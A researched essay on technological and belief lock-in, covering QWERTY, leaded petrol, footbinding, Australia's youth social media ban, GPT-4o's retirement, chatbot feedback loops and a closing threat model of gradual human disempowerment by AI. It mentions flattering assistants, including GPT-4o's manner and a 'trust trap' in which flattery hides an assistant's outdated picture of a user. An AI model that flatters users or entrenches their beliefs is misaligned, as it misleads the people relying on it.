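Lock-in can happen even if A is the better technology, but it does harm if B would have improved faster. Suppose everybody values A at 10 and B at 8 at first, but A gains 1 per adopter and B gains 2. The first person picks A, and so does everyone after that. After 20 adopters A is worth 30, but B would have been worth 48 if all 20 had chosen it. Each person chose the technology that was worth more at the time. B is still worth only 8, so the next person would need a payment of 22 to try it.

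The model assumes that people never switch and that the gains from adoption never run out. Arthur noted that if the gains level off, both technologies can survive side by side. His simplest example of lock-in was the side of the road on which people drive. Offering individual drivers a small payment to switch sides would be useless and dangerous. Yet Sweden changed sides in one morning, because the state made everyone switch at once. A large lead makes it expensive to persuade people one by one, but it matters much less if they can all switch together.

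### The dispute over QWERTY

The usual example of harmful lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. Christopher Sholes arranged its keys in 1873 so that the bars of his typewriter would jam less often. Remington made the machine, typists learned the layout, and employers bought machines their typists could use. Arthur thought the result plainly inefficient and cited a report that the Dvorak keyboard, invented in 1932, was 35 percent faster. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), by the economic historian Paul David, made the case famous. It cited US Navy experiments in which the speed typists gained by switching to Dvorak repaid the cost of retraining them within ten days.

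The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this account in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They found that the Navy had run its tests badly and that August Dvorak had probably been involved. In a better-controlled government study from 1956, retrained typists needed about 25 days of practice on the Dvorak keyboard to regain their old speed. After that, they improved less than QWERTY typists who got the same extra training. Liebowitz and Margolis also asked why employers hadn't retrained their typists if retraining paid for itself in ten days.

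An office could have retrained its own typists on the Dvorak keyboard layout without waiting for anyone else to switch. An employer might fear that a newly trained typist would leave for another job, but if the gains covered the cost of retraining within ten days, the typist would not have had to stay long. Most computers now include the Dvorak layout for free, yet few people use it. QWERTY is entrenched, but the evidence that it does much harm is weak.

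Liebowitz and Margolis later widened their criticism. They accepted that past choices often persist, and that some look regrettable in hindsight although nobody could have known better at the time. They saw a real failure only where people keep a harmful arrangement despite knowing of a better one and having more to gain from switching than they would give up. They doubted that anyone had found a convincing example of such a failure.

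David was more interested in what governments could do before a choice became hard to reverse. In a 1987 essay on technical standards, he called policy-makers "blind giants" who have the most power over a technology when they know the least about it. He also thought they might have only a very short time to influence it cheaply.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. If people would now lose more than they gain by removing a technology, Liebowitz and Margolis are right that they should leave it alone. But they may still have been better off keeping their options open earlier. Those who argue that the window is closing fear this kind of outcome, in which each decision to adopt AI is reasonable when people make it but the combined result is too hard to undo. It is easier to judge whether a technology has ever been both clearly harmful and worth removing by looking at things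 people did remove.

### Leaded petrol

Researchers at General Motors discovered in 1921 that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking, and motorists could buy leaded petrol from 1923. The next year, five workers died of lead poisoning after making the compound at a plant in New Jersey. Several doctors warned that car exhaust would slowly poison the public too. A committee appointed by the US Surgeon General investigated briefly and found no good grounds for a ban. For about the next forty years, companies with an interest in leaded petrol paid for most of the research on its safety.

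Collingridge's dilemma holds that a technology's harms are hard to foresee early and hard to correct later. It only partly fits the history of leaded gasoline. People had known for centuries that lead was poisonous, so the early ignorance was partly because people had not investigated. But the additive was hard to remove later because refineries and engines had come to depend on it.

Efforts to reduce other pollution helped end the dependence on leaded petrol. To meet new American limits on exhaust fumes, carmakers began fitting catalytic converters to most new cars in 1975. Lead ruins a converter, so filling stations had to sell unleaded petrol, and each new car with a converter added to the demand for it. Between 1976 and 1980 the average amount of lead in Americans' blood fell by more than a third. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996.

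Poorer countries took longer to phase out leaded petrol. UNEP began a campaign against it with governments and companies in 2002, when much of Africa still used it. Innospec, by then the last big maker of the additive, admitted in 2010 to bribing officials in Indonesia to keep the country buying it. Algeria was the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars, in July 2021, 97 years after the deaths in New Jersey. Some small aircraft still burn leaded fuel.

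Leaded petrol is a fairly good answer to Liebowitz and Margolis. It did great harm, a substitute existed, and the benefits of removing it far exceeded the costs. But the people who breathed the fumes were not the ones who chose the fuel, so sellers had little market incentive to change. The problem could be corrected, but the damage to children who grew up with lead in their blood is mostly irreversible.

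### Footbinding

Families in China bound their daughters' feet for about a thousand years, which crippled many of the girls. The custom then disappeared quickly in some places. In Dingxian, a rural district south of Beijing, about 99 percent of women born before 1890 had bound feet, and almost none born after 1919 did.

The political scientist Gerry Mackie explained this collapse in *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (1996). In his account, parents bound a girl's feet because they feared no respectable family would otherwise accept her as a bride. Even a mother who hated the custom could follow it, because stopping alone would only harm her daughter's prospects. As in Arthur's model, each family's best choice depended on how many other families followed the custom.

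Reformers in the late nineteenth century founded associations whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. The second promise mattered because it gave daughters with unbound feet men to marry. If 50 of a district's 1,000 families took the pledge, footbinding would still be the rule there, but a daughter of one of the 50 could expect to find a husband among the other 49. The families did not need to persuade a majority first, and each new member made the pledge safer for the next.

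Not everyone thinks marriage was the main reason for footbinding. The anthropologists Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates, who interviewed more than 1,800 elderly women for *Bound Feet, Young Hands* (2017), argued that binding kept young girls sitting at home, where they spun and wove for the family's income, and that the custom lost its purpose when factories made cloth more cheaply. If so, the pledges succeeded partly because the economy was already weakening the custom. The two explanations are compatible. Local differences in trade might explain why footbinding lasted decades longer in some regions.

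State bans had mixed results. China's Manchu rulers tried to forbid footbinding in the seventeenth century and gave up. The republic banned it again in 1912 with more success, but by then many families already wanted to stop.

### Australia's social media ban

Australia is now trying to remove the custom of children having social media accounts, which is less than a generation old. Since 10 December 2025, the law has required large platforms to take reasonable steps to stop people under 16 from having accounts. Children who keep an account face no penalty, and neither do their parents.

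Platforms soon removed, deactivated or restricted about 4.7 million accounts, according to the regulator, eSafety, as reported by Social Media Today. This count is a poor measure of what children do, because one child can have several accounts and can open another. eSafety's survey for *Early days, early insights* (2026) is more useful. Researchers questioned more than 4,000 parents and children around the time the ban began. They went back to roughly 1,000 of the same families in March and April 2026, according to Stanford Social Media Lab's *Australia's Age Ban, Three Months In*.

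| Children aged 10 to 15 | Before the ban | Three months later |
|---|---|---|
| Had an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Used at least one restricted platform | almost 86% | just over 81% |
| Used social media at least daily | about 60% | about 58% |
| Agreed that most children their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Agreed that those without it are missing out | 43.3% | 36.3% |

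The usage figures come from The Straits Times' *Most Aussie teens still on social media 3 months after ban* (2026). Half of the children who still had an account said the platform had never asked them to confirm their age. Others had claimed to be at least 16, or the platform had overestimated their age. So the survey is mainly evidence about what happens when companies don't enforce a ban, and much weaker evidence about whether teenagers would manage without social media.

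A separate University of Newcastle study followed 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17. It found that more than 85 percent of the under-16s still used restricted platforms after three months, according to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026). Some used fake accounts, and others borrowed accounts from a friend or relative.

Beliefs about what other children do shifted more than behaviour did. If teenagers use social media largely because their friends do, a child who thinks fewer classmates are online has less reason to stay. Parents also felt slightly less pressure to allow what other parents allowed. These changes are small, and eSafety had no comparison group of similar children outside the ban. The school calendar could explain some of them, because the first survey ran up to the summer holidays and the second followed children's return to school.

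The share of parents who did not know that their child had recently used social media rose from 23.3 to 33.3 percent. If children are hiding their use, the ban may make the harms of social media harder to detect.

The government has responded by doubling the maximum penalty for companies to A$109.2 million, and in October 2026 the communications minister said she expected court action over Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to sue Facebook, TikTok for alleged breaches of ban* (2026). CBS News' *Australia's under-16 social media ban faces compliance challenges* reports that opponents are asking the High Court to strike down the law as a limit on political communication.

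The measurements don't yet cover a full year of the ban, because eSafety scheduled its twelve-month survey for November and December 2026. The ban could become more effective over time. Within six years, everyone aged 10 to 15 will have been under 10 when it began, and it is probably easier to keep a child from starting than to make a fifteen-year-old stop.

### The retirement of GPT-4o

People have already tried to prevent the removal of an AI system. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users objected, including some who had grown attached to the old model's warm and flattering manner. OpenAI gave way, and on 12 August its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that GPT-4o was back, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025). VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default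 for all paying ChatGPT users* reported that all paying customers could use it and that Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI gave 15 days' notice that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and this time it did so. Business and education customers could use the model in their customised chatbots until 3 April (OpenAI 2026, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*).

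OpenAI justified retiring GPT-4o by saying that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it on a given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so this share could still be several hundred thousand people. The figure probably also understates how much people liked the model. Only paying customers could select it, and many people use whatever a program offers by default, so OpenAI had helped cause the low usage it later cited.

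The protest delayed the removal by six months. The objectors are a good example of what David called "angry orphans", people whose chosen technology is no longer supported. They had little power because OpenAI ran the model on its own computers and could switch everyone to another model.

OpenAI was more careful with software that depended on GPT-4o. Other companies can build OpenAI's models into their products through a connection called an API. According to OpenAI's help page *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*, retiring the model from ChatGPT left API access unchanged. A person can switch chatbots right away, but a company may have to test and rewrite its product before switching models.

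### What made removal possible, and what holds for AI

Four conditions helped in these cases, though none of the cases had all four in full.

| Case | Substitute | Concentrated suppliers | Public pledges | State power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol | Unleaded petrol | Yes, but they resisted | Minor | Decisive |
| Footbinding | Leaving feet unbound | No supplier | Important | Failed at first, helped later |
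| Social media for under-16s | Partial, such as messaging and games | Yes, with weak compliance | None | Strong law, small effect so far |
| GPT-4o | Newer models | One company | None | None |

Good substitutes seem to matter most, since all three completed removals had one. One AI model can easily replace another, as when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, but OpenAI's customers went on using AI as much as before. Replacing AI in general would mean returning to human work and older software, which is possible only as long as people keep the necessary skills and staff.

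A technology with few suppliers can be removed quickly if they cooperate. A few companies run the most capable AI services, and each can withdraw a model from everyone at once, which no maker of petrol or typewriters could do. This is a good reason to doubt that AI must become harder to remove than older technologies. However, developers can't withdraw models they have published for anyone to download, because copies remain on other people's computers. Having few suppliers also doesn't help if the supplier wants to keep the system running. An AI company might be fighting for its whole business, rather than for a single product as Innospec was.

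Public pledges look less promising. Chinese families who pledged to give up footbinding could marry their children to one another, which removed most of the disadvantage of quitting. A firm that gives up AI may lose customers to rivals that keep it, even if a hundred other firms have made the same promise. Pledges could work better where the members deal mainly with each other. For example, schools and universities could agree to rely on supervised exams, so that a pupil who never used AI would lose little. Individuals can give up AI more freely than the Chinese families could give up footbinding, because a chatbot works just as well for someone whose friends don't use it.

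Governments can order a company to switch off a service, and they can make everyone change at the same time, as Sweden did with its drivers. Australia's experience suggests that they also need to check for themselves whether companies obey, and to set penalties large enough to matter to a very rich company. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, takes in more than A$109.2 million in a day. A government would also find it harder to remove a system that its own tax office and army had come to rely on, particularly if rival countries meant to keep theirs.

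Arthur's model gives a reason to act before the lead is large. To apply Collingridge's remedy, a hospital that adopts an AI service could keep its older procedures in working order and require software that can run on more than one company's model. Both precautions cost money every year, and a hospital under pressure to cut spending may drop them once the service has worked well for a while.

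## Whether AI systems could fix a society's beliefs in place

AI could interfere with correction by making people's beliefs more alike and slower to change, even if every system could still be switched off. People have to doubt a practice before they will correct it. A hospital that keeps its old procedures in working order will go back to them only if its staff see a reason to, and the families who gave up footbinding had to doubt the custom before they could pledge to abandon it.

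The proposed mechanism is a feedback loop. Companies train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on text people have written. Millions of people ask the chatbots for advice and repeat some of what they read. Companies then train new models on what those people write next. A government could also use AI to preserve beliefs on purpose, but the loop could occur without anyone intending it.

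Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues used the term "value-lock" in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) for the risk that models trained on old text would keep reproducing attitudes that social movements had since challenged. In *Machine Culture* (2023), Levin Brinkmann and colleagues argued more broadly that intelligent machines now help to create, pass on and select the ideas that make up a culture.

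A company can try to keep chatbot-written text out of its training data. But Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) argue in *The social consequences of AI delegation* that chatbots would still influence the data, because people who have taken a chatbot's advice also write and act differently when working alone. No filter can recover what those people would have written if they had never used a chatbot.

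### How a belief can come back as evidence

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that opened jam keeps for six weeks. The company trains its next model partly on her conversations and thousands like them, and the new model gives her about the same figure. She treats this as a second opinion, although it comes partly from her own claim. She becomes more confident and repeats the claim to the chatbot, and the next round of training gives it more weight.

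Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, built a mathematical model of this double counting. One AI adviser and *N* − 1 users all estimate the same unknown quantity. Each round, they each take a new measurement, which is right on average but has random error. Each user combines all of their own measurements with the adviser's current belief, and the adviser combines its measurements with the beliefs of all the users. The users don't talk to one another.

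The adviser gives each user's belief a weight of λ₁, which stands for how strongly the company trains its model on user data. Each user gives the adviser's belief a weight of λ₂. A weight of 1 means counting the other's stated confidence in full, and a weight of 0.1 means dividing it by ten.

If the adviser gains one unit of confidence, each user picks up λ₂ units from it and passes back λ₁ times that amount, so the users together return (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ units. If this product is below 1, the returned confidence shrinks with each round trip, and new measurements bring everyone to the truth. If it is above 1, the returned confidence grows with each round trip until it outweighs any new measurements. The group then settles on a wrong value, and everyone becomes more and more certain of it.

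With one adviser and 100 users (*N* = 101), the outcome depends on trust as follows:

| Trust in each direction | (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ | One unit of confidence after five round trips | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.001 | Belief approaches the truth |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 | Belief approaches the truth, with too much confidence |
| 0.2 | 4 | 1,024 | Belief locks in at a wrong value |

The outcome changes abruptly at the threshold. In simulations by Qiu and colleagues, beliefs approached the truth when the product was 0.9, but all 15 runs settled on a wrong value when it was 1.1. The researchers also proved that lock-in can still occur if trust differs between users and changes slowly over time.

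The main theorem's wording must be a mistake. As printed, the theorem is about each party's private estimate, which uses only that party's own measurements. Such estimates always approach the truth as measurements accumulate, because random errors cancel out. The proof in the appendix measures the error in the aggregate belief, which includes what each party has heard from others, and the theorem makes sense only for that belief.

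In this model, a belief is wrong unless it is exactly right. The locked-in belief is roughly an average of everyone's early measurements, so it could still be very close to the truth. The average of 100 independent measurements is typically off by only about a tenth as much as a single one. Lock-in would do more harm if most users began with the same mistake, or if the truth later changed, because the group would then hardly respond to new evidence.

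The false belief also lasts only while users trust the adviser. In every round, users combine their private estimates afresh with the adviser's belief, so a user who stopped listening would go back to the private estimate at once. A society in this state could still correct itself if something made people doubt the adviser. Real people would find this harder, because they rarely keep their own estimates separate from what they have been told. Someone who has heard a claim from a friend, a newspaper and a chatbot may not remember which came first, or whether the friend got it from a chatbot.

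With a million users, the threshold seems easy to cross, since any mutual trust above 0.001 is enough. But people tend to give each voice less weight as a group grows, as Qiu and colleagues acknowledge. If a company gave all its users together the weight of one equal partner, λ₁ would be 1/(*N* − 1) and the product would be λ₂. Lock-in would then require users to trust the chatbot more than their own evidence, regardless of how many users there were. Nobody has measured either weight for a real chatbot, so the model shows how lock-in could happen but not whether today's systems are close to it.

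### Simulated users and real conversations

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in ordinary language. They used GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, to play 100 people and an authority they consulted. The authority was supposed to be an expert but got its views from the group. The four topics came from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. They included whether population decline would be good for young people and whether US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had betrayed her ideals by not retiring earlier.

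After 200 rounds, nearly all the simulated people held similar views. On a scale where 0 and 1 were opposed positions, each group ended near 0.1 or 0.9. Eight runs with different topics and starting opinions gave the same pattern.

The instructions may partly explain why the simulated people ended up at an extreme. They required an unambiguous stance in fewer than ten words and forbade calling the matter complex, which left little room for a moderate answer. The simulated people also received no new evidence and all ran on the same model, which probably made agreement easier. The simulation is therefore stronger evidence that a group can converge through a shared adviser than that the group would end up at an extreme.

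For evidence about real people, the researchers used WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 users had with OpenAI's models through a third-party website over about a year. They used a language model to list the concepts in each conversation and arranged more than five million of these in a tree, with general subjects near the root. They counted a set of messages as diverse if two concepts picked at random from it usually shared only a very general subject. They focused on the 2.5 percent of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

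Over the year, the diversity of these value-laden concepts fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers then looked at the dates when the website switched to a newer version of a model. Most outside influences change gradually, so a sudden bend in the trend on such a date suggests that the new version contributed to it. On their main measure, diversity turned downward at all three switches they could study, although other measures gave mixed results for the last GPT-3.5 switch.

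The researchers also followed the most active 1 percent of users to check whether the same individuals changed or the website attracted different people. After controlling for time, language and other factors, they found that version changes were associated with lower diversity on all six measures, but the association was statistically significant on only two and narrowly missed significance on the main one (p = 0.07).

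Even a solid drop at a version change would not prove that the loop exists. A new version can differ in many ways, such as refusing more questions or being better at programming, and any of these might change what people write to it. The loop exists only if the company trained the new version on beliefs that an older version had already influenced. Messages are also a poor guide to beliefs, since a person who stops asking a chatbot about religion may be as devout as ever.

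The tasks people brought to WildChat also changed. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found that the share of conversations aimed at gathering information fell from 22.7 to 11.3 percent, which could by itself alter the range of concepts. It also found that users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot sent about 1.5 times as many messages per conversation at the end of the period as at the start, while WildChat users sent slightly fewer. Results from one chatbot's users may therefore not hold for another's.

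WildChat's conversations date from 2023 and early 2024, when chatbots were far less capable and fewer people relied on them. There seems to be no direct replication on newer chatbots, but several 2026 studies of chat records are relevant, and some found growing variety. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) found that individual users raised an increasingly wide range of topics over time, with a marked rise after OpenAI released GPT-4o. People used GPT-4o less for programming than GPT-3.5, and more for health questions and role-play. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) also found that use had broadened towards conversational and personal subjects.

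*Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) compared each chatbot user's messages in their real order with the same messages shuffled, and found that people's requests and wording grew more alike over time. Users' early conversations were also correlated with their later habits and with how long they kept using the chatbot, which suggests path dependence.

These findings are compatible. A man who once used a chatbot only for spreadsheets may now also ask it about his marriage and his knee, but phrase every question the same way. None of the studies measured what users believe about these subjects, although wider use gives a chatbot more opportunities to influence them.

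### Personal assistants and changing values

The people in Qiu and colleagues' model share one adviser and try to learn a fact that never changes. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), all of Google DeepMind, studied nearly the opposite case in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*. In their model, everyone has a personal AI assistant, and the values that serve people best shift as technology and living conditions change.

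The model represents a person's values as a position in space. At each step, the person moves 5 percent of the way towards the values that currently work best. The assistant keeps an estimate of the person's values and pulls the person towards it with strength α. It updates the estimate at speed λ, where 1 would mean replacing the estimate with the person's current values. Because the estimate always lags behind, the assistant in effect pulls people towards values they used to hold.

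The equations for a single user, without the influence of friends or chance, give these results:

| Pull of the assistant (α) | Speed of its updates (λ) | Steps a user lags behind steady change | Steps to close half the gap after a sudden change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | None | 20 | 14 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 40 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 120 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 40 | 27 |

With α and λ both at the model's default of 0.1, the assistant doubles the lag. A stronger pull makes the lag six times as long, but faster updates remove most of the added lag.

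Users may not notice a problem. In the model, they rely on an assistant less when its picture of them is out of date, but the gap between the two depends only on how fast conditions change and how fast the assistant updates. An assistant with a strong pull therefore seems as accurate as one with a weak pull, because it holds back both the person and the picture. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. A flattering assistant would make it worse by hiding how outdated its picture was.

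This is a delay rather than lock-in. Once conditions stop changing, the assistant catches up with the user and its pull disappears, so the user reaches the best values. In one simulation, people with a strongly influential assistant were still far from the new values when the run ended, 120 steps after a sudden change. Judging by the table, they would probably have reached them eventually.

A delay could still be serious because a population that takes several times as long to revise its values has less time to act before a technology becomes entrenched, which would sharpen Collingridge's dilemma. Public opinion also shapes institutions. If institutions followed opinion as strongly as people adapt to conditions, society without assistants would change at half the speed of the outside pressure. With assistants, it would change at a third of that speed at the default settings and a seventh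 with α at 0.5. Tomašev and colleagues call this mutual slowing "double stagnation".

The model assumes that adapting is good. The paper acknowledges that values can shift in a harmful direction, for example towards contempt for human rights, and that an assistant that held people to their earlier views might then protect them. The model doesn't distinguish between a society that is slow to accept a needed reform and one that is slow to accept a dictatorship.

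Their remedy also conflicts with Qiu and colleagues' model. A fast-learning assistant keeps up with its user, but in the model a shared adviser that learns strongly from its users amplifies their errors. An assistant could avoid this by separating what it learns about a user from what it learns about the world. For example, it could quickly learn that a user has become a vegetarian, and plan meals accordingly, without treating this as evidence about whether meat is bad for the heart.

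Giving everyone a separate assistant would also weaken the collective echo. With only one user, (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ equals λ₁λ₂, which exceeds 1 only if at least one side trusts the other more than itself. Qiu and colleagues note that personalisation would replace one large echo chamber with many small ones, which is bad for each person inside but leaves society with more than one opinion. Real assistants fall between a single shared assistant and fully separate ones, because the same few companies train the underlying models. Tomašev and colleagues found that when a developer builds one set of values into every assistant, distinct subcultures become more alike even if their members have little contact.

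### Effects on speech and ideas

Chatbots overuse certain words, so one way to check whether they change people at all is to see whether people start using those words more. Written text is hard to interpret because a chatbot may have written it. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites an estimate that people had used a language model on at least 13.5 percent of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024. Unscripted speech is better evidence because the speaker has to come up with the words.

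*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025) compared conversations from 17 podcasts, mostly about science and technology, before and after ChatGPT's release in 2022, a total of 22.1 million words. Use of 20 words that chatbots favour rose by a weighted average of about 23 percent. Use of their synonyms rose by only about 3 percent, which could easily be chance.

The changes varied a lot from word to word. Use of "surpass" and "boast" more than doubled, but "crucial" fell by 25 percent and "realm" by 18 percent. "Delve", the best-known example, rose by 47 percent, but speakers used it only about 30 times before ChatGPT and 50 times after, so the increase was not statistically significant. Some changes may reflect a shift in subject matter. For example, technology podcasts probably use "align" more because they now talk more about aligning AI. Anderson and colleagues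 leave open whether AI caused the shift in word use.

*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* describes a much larger analysis, which covered about 740,000 hours of podcasts and 360,000 academic talks. It found that the use of "delve", "meticulous" and similar words rose abruptly after ChatGPT's release. It attributed the rise to ChatGPT using synthetic control, which estimates how a trend would have continued without some event. The podcasts are stronger evidence than the academic talks, which often follow a script that a chatbot may have helped to write.

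The words that AI models overuse, such as "delve", seem to come from the stage of training in which people rate a model's answers and developers adjust the model to fit the ratings. If so, the preferences of a fairly small group of raters have influenced how other people speak. This is some evidence that models can influence the public, which experiments on AI persuasion also support. But someone who starts saying "delve" has not necessarily changed any opinion, and people can stop using a fashionable word as easily as they started.

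Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno point to experiments on ideas, which are closer to beliefs than words are. In these experiments, generative AI improved the quality or novelty of each person's work but made different people's work more alike. Like the adopters in Arthur's model, each writer may have good reason to be pleased with the result, and so no personal incentive to stop using AI.

Newer models still seem to propose less varied ideas than people do. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) measured the variety of the first ideas that people and models proposed. People scored 14.29, GPT-4o scored 8.71, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 9.14 by default. Gemini's score rose to 14.11 when the researchers instructed it to answer as many different ordinary people.

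The way people work with a model also affects how similar their ideas become. *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025) measured how far each participant's idea was from the average idea, before and after working with an AI system. The distance shrank by 0.09 when the model led the work and by 0.03 when it offered suggestions, but grew by 0.07 when it only asked questions. A company could therefore reduce sameness by having its product ask questions, although many customers would probably prefer answers.

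### What could interrupt the loop

In Qiu and colleagues' model, fact-checking would have to lower users' trust in the adviser to work. Users receive new, unbiased measurements in every round and still end up wrong, because the adviser's echo of their own beliefs outweighs the measurements. In the example with 100 users and mutual trust of 0.2, users would need to cut their trust to below 0.05, or the company would need to cut its reliance on user data by the same amount.

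Developers can also give a model sources of knowledge that don't depend on what its users think. For example, they can train it on mathematical problems whose answers a computer can check. This should help most with questions that have such answers, and much less with moral and political questions, such as whether a society treats its prisoners fairly. Beliefs about these moral and political questions are the ones reformers most need to change.

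Competition could also help. If the 100 users divided equally among five independent advisers, each would have 20 users, and the product would fall from 4 to 0.8, below the threshold. With hundreds of millions of users, dividing by five might make no difference. The advisers would also have to be independent, but rival companies train their models on much of the same public text. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno therefore list the number of providers and the similarity of different models' answers among the conditions that decide whether advice becomes uniform. They add that varied questions, culturally diverse models and distrust of machines could all keep people's decisions different.

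A company that never retrained its model would break the loop, but it would also produce the value-lock that Bender and her colleagues feared. Repeated training may also amplify a model's traits less than the loop requires. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) tested whether traits grow stronger as developers train models again and again on model-written text. An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect, so the title suggests that traits mostly do not grow stronger. By contrast, an earlier mathematical proof showed that, under its assumptions, such repetition must increase a model's existing biases. A trait that stays constant could still spread as more people use the model, but without the runaway growth in Qiu and colleagues' model.

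The weakest step in the evidence is the inference from less diversity to lock-in. Opinions also become less diverse when people learn something. Hardly anyone in London still blames cholera on foul air, for example. A drop in diversity therefore can't show by itself that beliefs are locked in. In Qiu and colleagues' model, everyone converges whether the product is above or below 1, but they converge on the truth and remain open to new evidence only when it is below 1.

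People also have to adopt a chatbot's views before those views can become locked in. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno distinguish looking something up from delegation, in which a person acts on an AI system's answer with little checking or thought. They conclude that nobody yet knows how common delegation is, because most studies ask people what they do or would do instead of observing their decisions.

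Experiments could settle much of this. Qiu and colleagues suggest that AI companies randomly vary what their chatbots tell different users and follow the results over time. Outside researchers could do something similar with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers. Testing for lock-in would also require showing a chatbot's regular users and a comparison group good evidence against a belief the chatbot had encouraged, and seeing whether the regular users were slower to change their minds.

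## Whether reliance on AI could take away people's means of correction

In August 1980, workers at the Gdańsk shipyard in Poland went on strike and made the communist government accept an independent trade union. The government crushed the union under martial law the next year, but after new strikes in 1988 it had to negotiate again. Although it had an army and a police force, it still needed workers to build ships. People who agree that something is wrong can often force a change because someone powerful needs their work, money or obedience. If AI systems did the work instead, people who agreed that something was wrong could have much less power to change it.

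### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose this influence bit by bit, without any AI system seeking power. Their argument has six steps:

1. People steer economies, cultures and states deliberately, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy.
2. These systems also serve people because they need human labour and thought. This keeps them roughly in line with human interests even when nobody plans it.
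3. AI will offer a more competitive substitute in almost every role, including decision-making, art and companionship.
4. As AI takes over these roles, both kinds of influence weaken.
5. Where a system rewards something people don't want, AI may pursue it more aggressively than people did.
6. Losses in one system cause losses in the others, until the loss is effectively irreversible.

The fourth step also applies to means of correction other than strikes. A boycott hardly affects a company whose customers are other automated companies. A government that fights with drones doesn't have to worry about conscripts refusing to fire. People can still vote, but Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the current law is.

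Economists disagree about the third step. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models work as a set of tasks that machines take over in turn, starting with the simplest. If there are enough extremely complex tasks, people always have work and wages may rise forever. If human tasks have a maximum complexity and machines reach it, wages collapse. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* adds that some goods are "human-intrinsic", meaning that part of their value comes from a person providing them. For example, people still watch human chess players although computers play better. Such work might keep people in wages without giving them much leverage, because a strike by the people who do it wouldn't bring down a government.

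### How culture could stop depending on people

Culture evolves as people copy some stories, customs and beliefs and forget others. Until now every belief has needed living people to hold it, which limited what could last. The Shakers, an American Christian sect, forbade sex, so they had to recruit all their members from outside. They numbered several thousand in the nineteenth century, and only a handful remain.

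Kulveit and colleagues think AI could loosen this limit in several ways. AI systems can produce text, music and video very cheaply, so they could supply most of what people read and watch. People who turn to AI for company will pick up fewer habits and beliefs from one another. Software can test many versions of a message and keep whichever holds attention best, so content that exploits psychological weaknesses could become more effective faster than people learn to resist it. Some culture might pass mainly between AI systems, and people might need an AI system's help to understand it. Once an economy no longer needs human workers, a society that adopts beliefs harmful to people will no longer fall behind its neighbours. All this could happen without the belief loop between chatbots and users, even if AI companies never trained on their users' opinions.

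The last mechanism is the most distinctive, but the limit it would weaken was already loose. Culture has had to keep people alive and productive, but not well or free. Footbinding, for example, lasted about a thousand years because girls with bound feet could still spin and weave. Weakening the limit would therefore matter most for beliefs that make human survival or authority seem unimportant. A coauthor of the paper has said that the worst outcome would be the spread of the idea that people should hand power to AI as quickly as possible.

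The AI researcher Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, objected that people with money would still decide which culture sells. He argued that those who fell for harmful content would visibly do badly, and others would copy people who were flourishing. A *Gradual Disempowerment* co-author replied that culture largely determines what consumers want. He said that Elon Musk's opinions, for example, respond to anonymous political accounts run by people in India and Pakistan with less than a ten-millionth of Musk's wealth. Davidson answered that people would own the AI systems that produce culture. But people also own today's clickbait sites, and those owners have not been careful about how they affect readers.

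### How the three systems weaken one another

People often use their influence in one system to repair another. Drivers had little reason to refuse leaded petrol, for example, but governments could ban it. Kulveit and colleagues fear that people will lose influence over the economy, culture and government at the same time. Companies that earn most of a country's income can pay for media and lobbying, which changes what voters accept. Voters who have got used to automation may then support laws that speed it up.

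Davidson asked why the systems would not keep one another in good order instead, since they start out that way. A toy calculation shows that either outcome is possible. In it, people's influence in each system starts at 100 percent. Every year, AI removes a fixed share of what remains, and people win back a fifth of what they have lost. In one version, people recover this fifth regardless of their influence in the other two systems. In the other, the share they recover shrinks in proportion to that influence, so at half influence they win back only a tenth.

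| Influence lost each year | Long-run influence if repair is independent | Long-run influence if repair depends on the other systems |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 75% |
| 10% | 67% | 50% |
| 15% | 57% | 25% |
| 20% | 50% | 0% |
| 30% | 40% | 0% |

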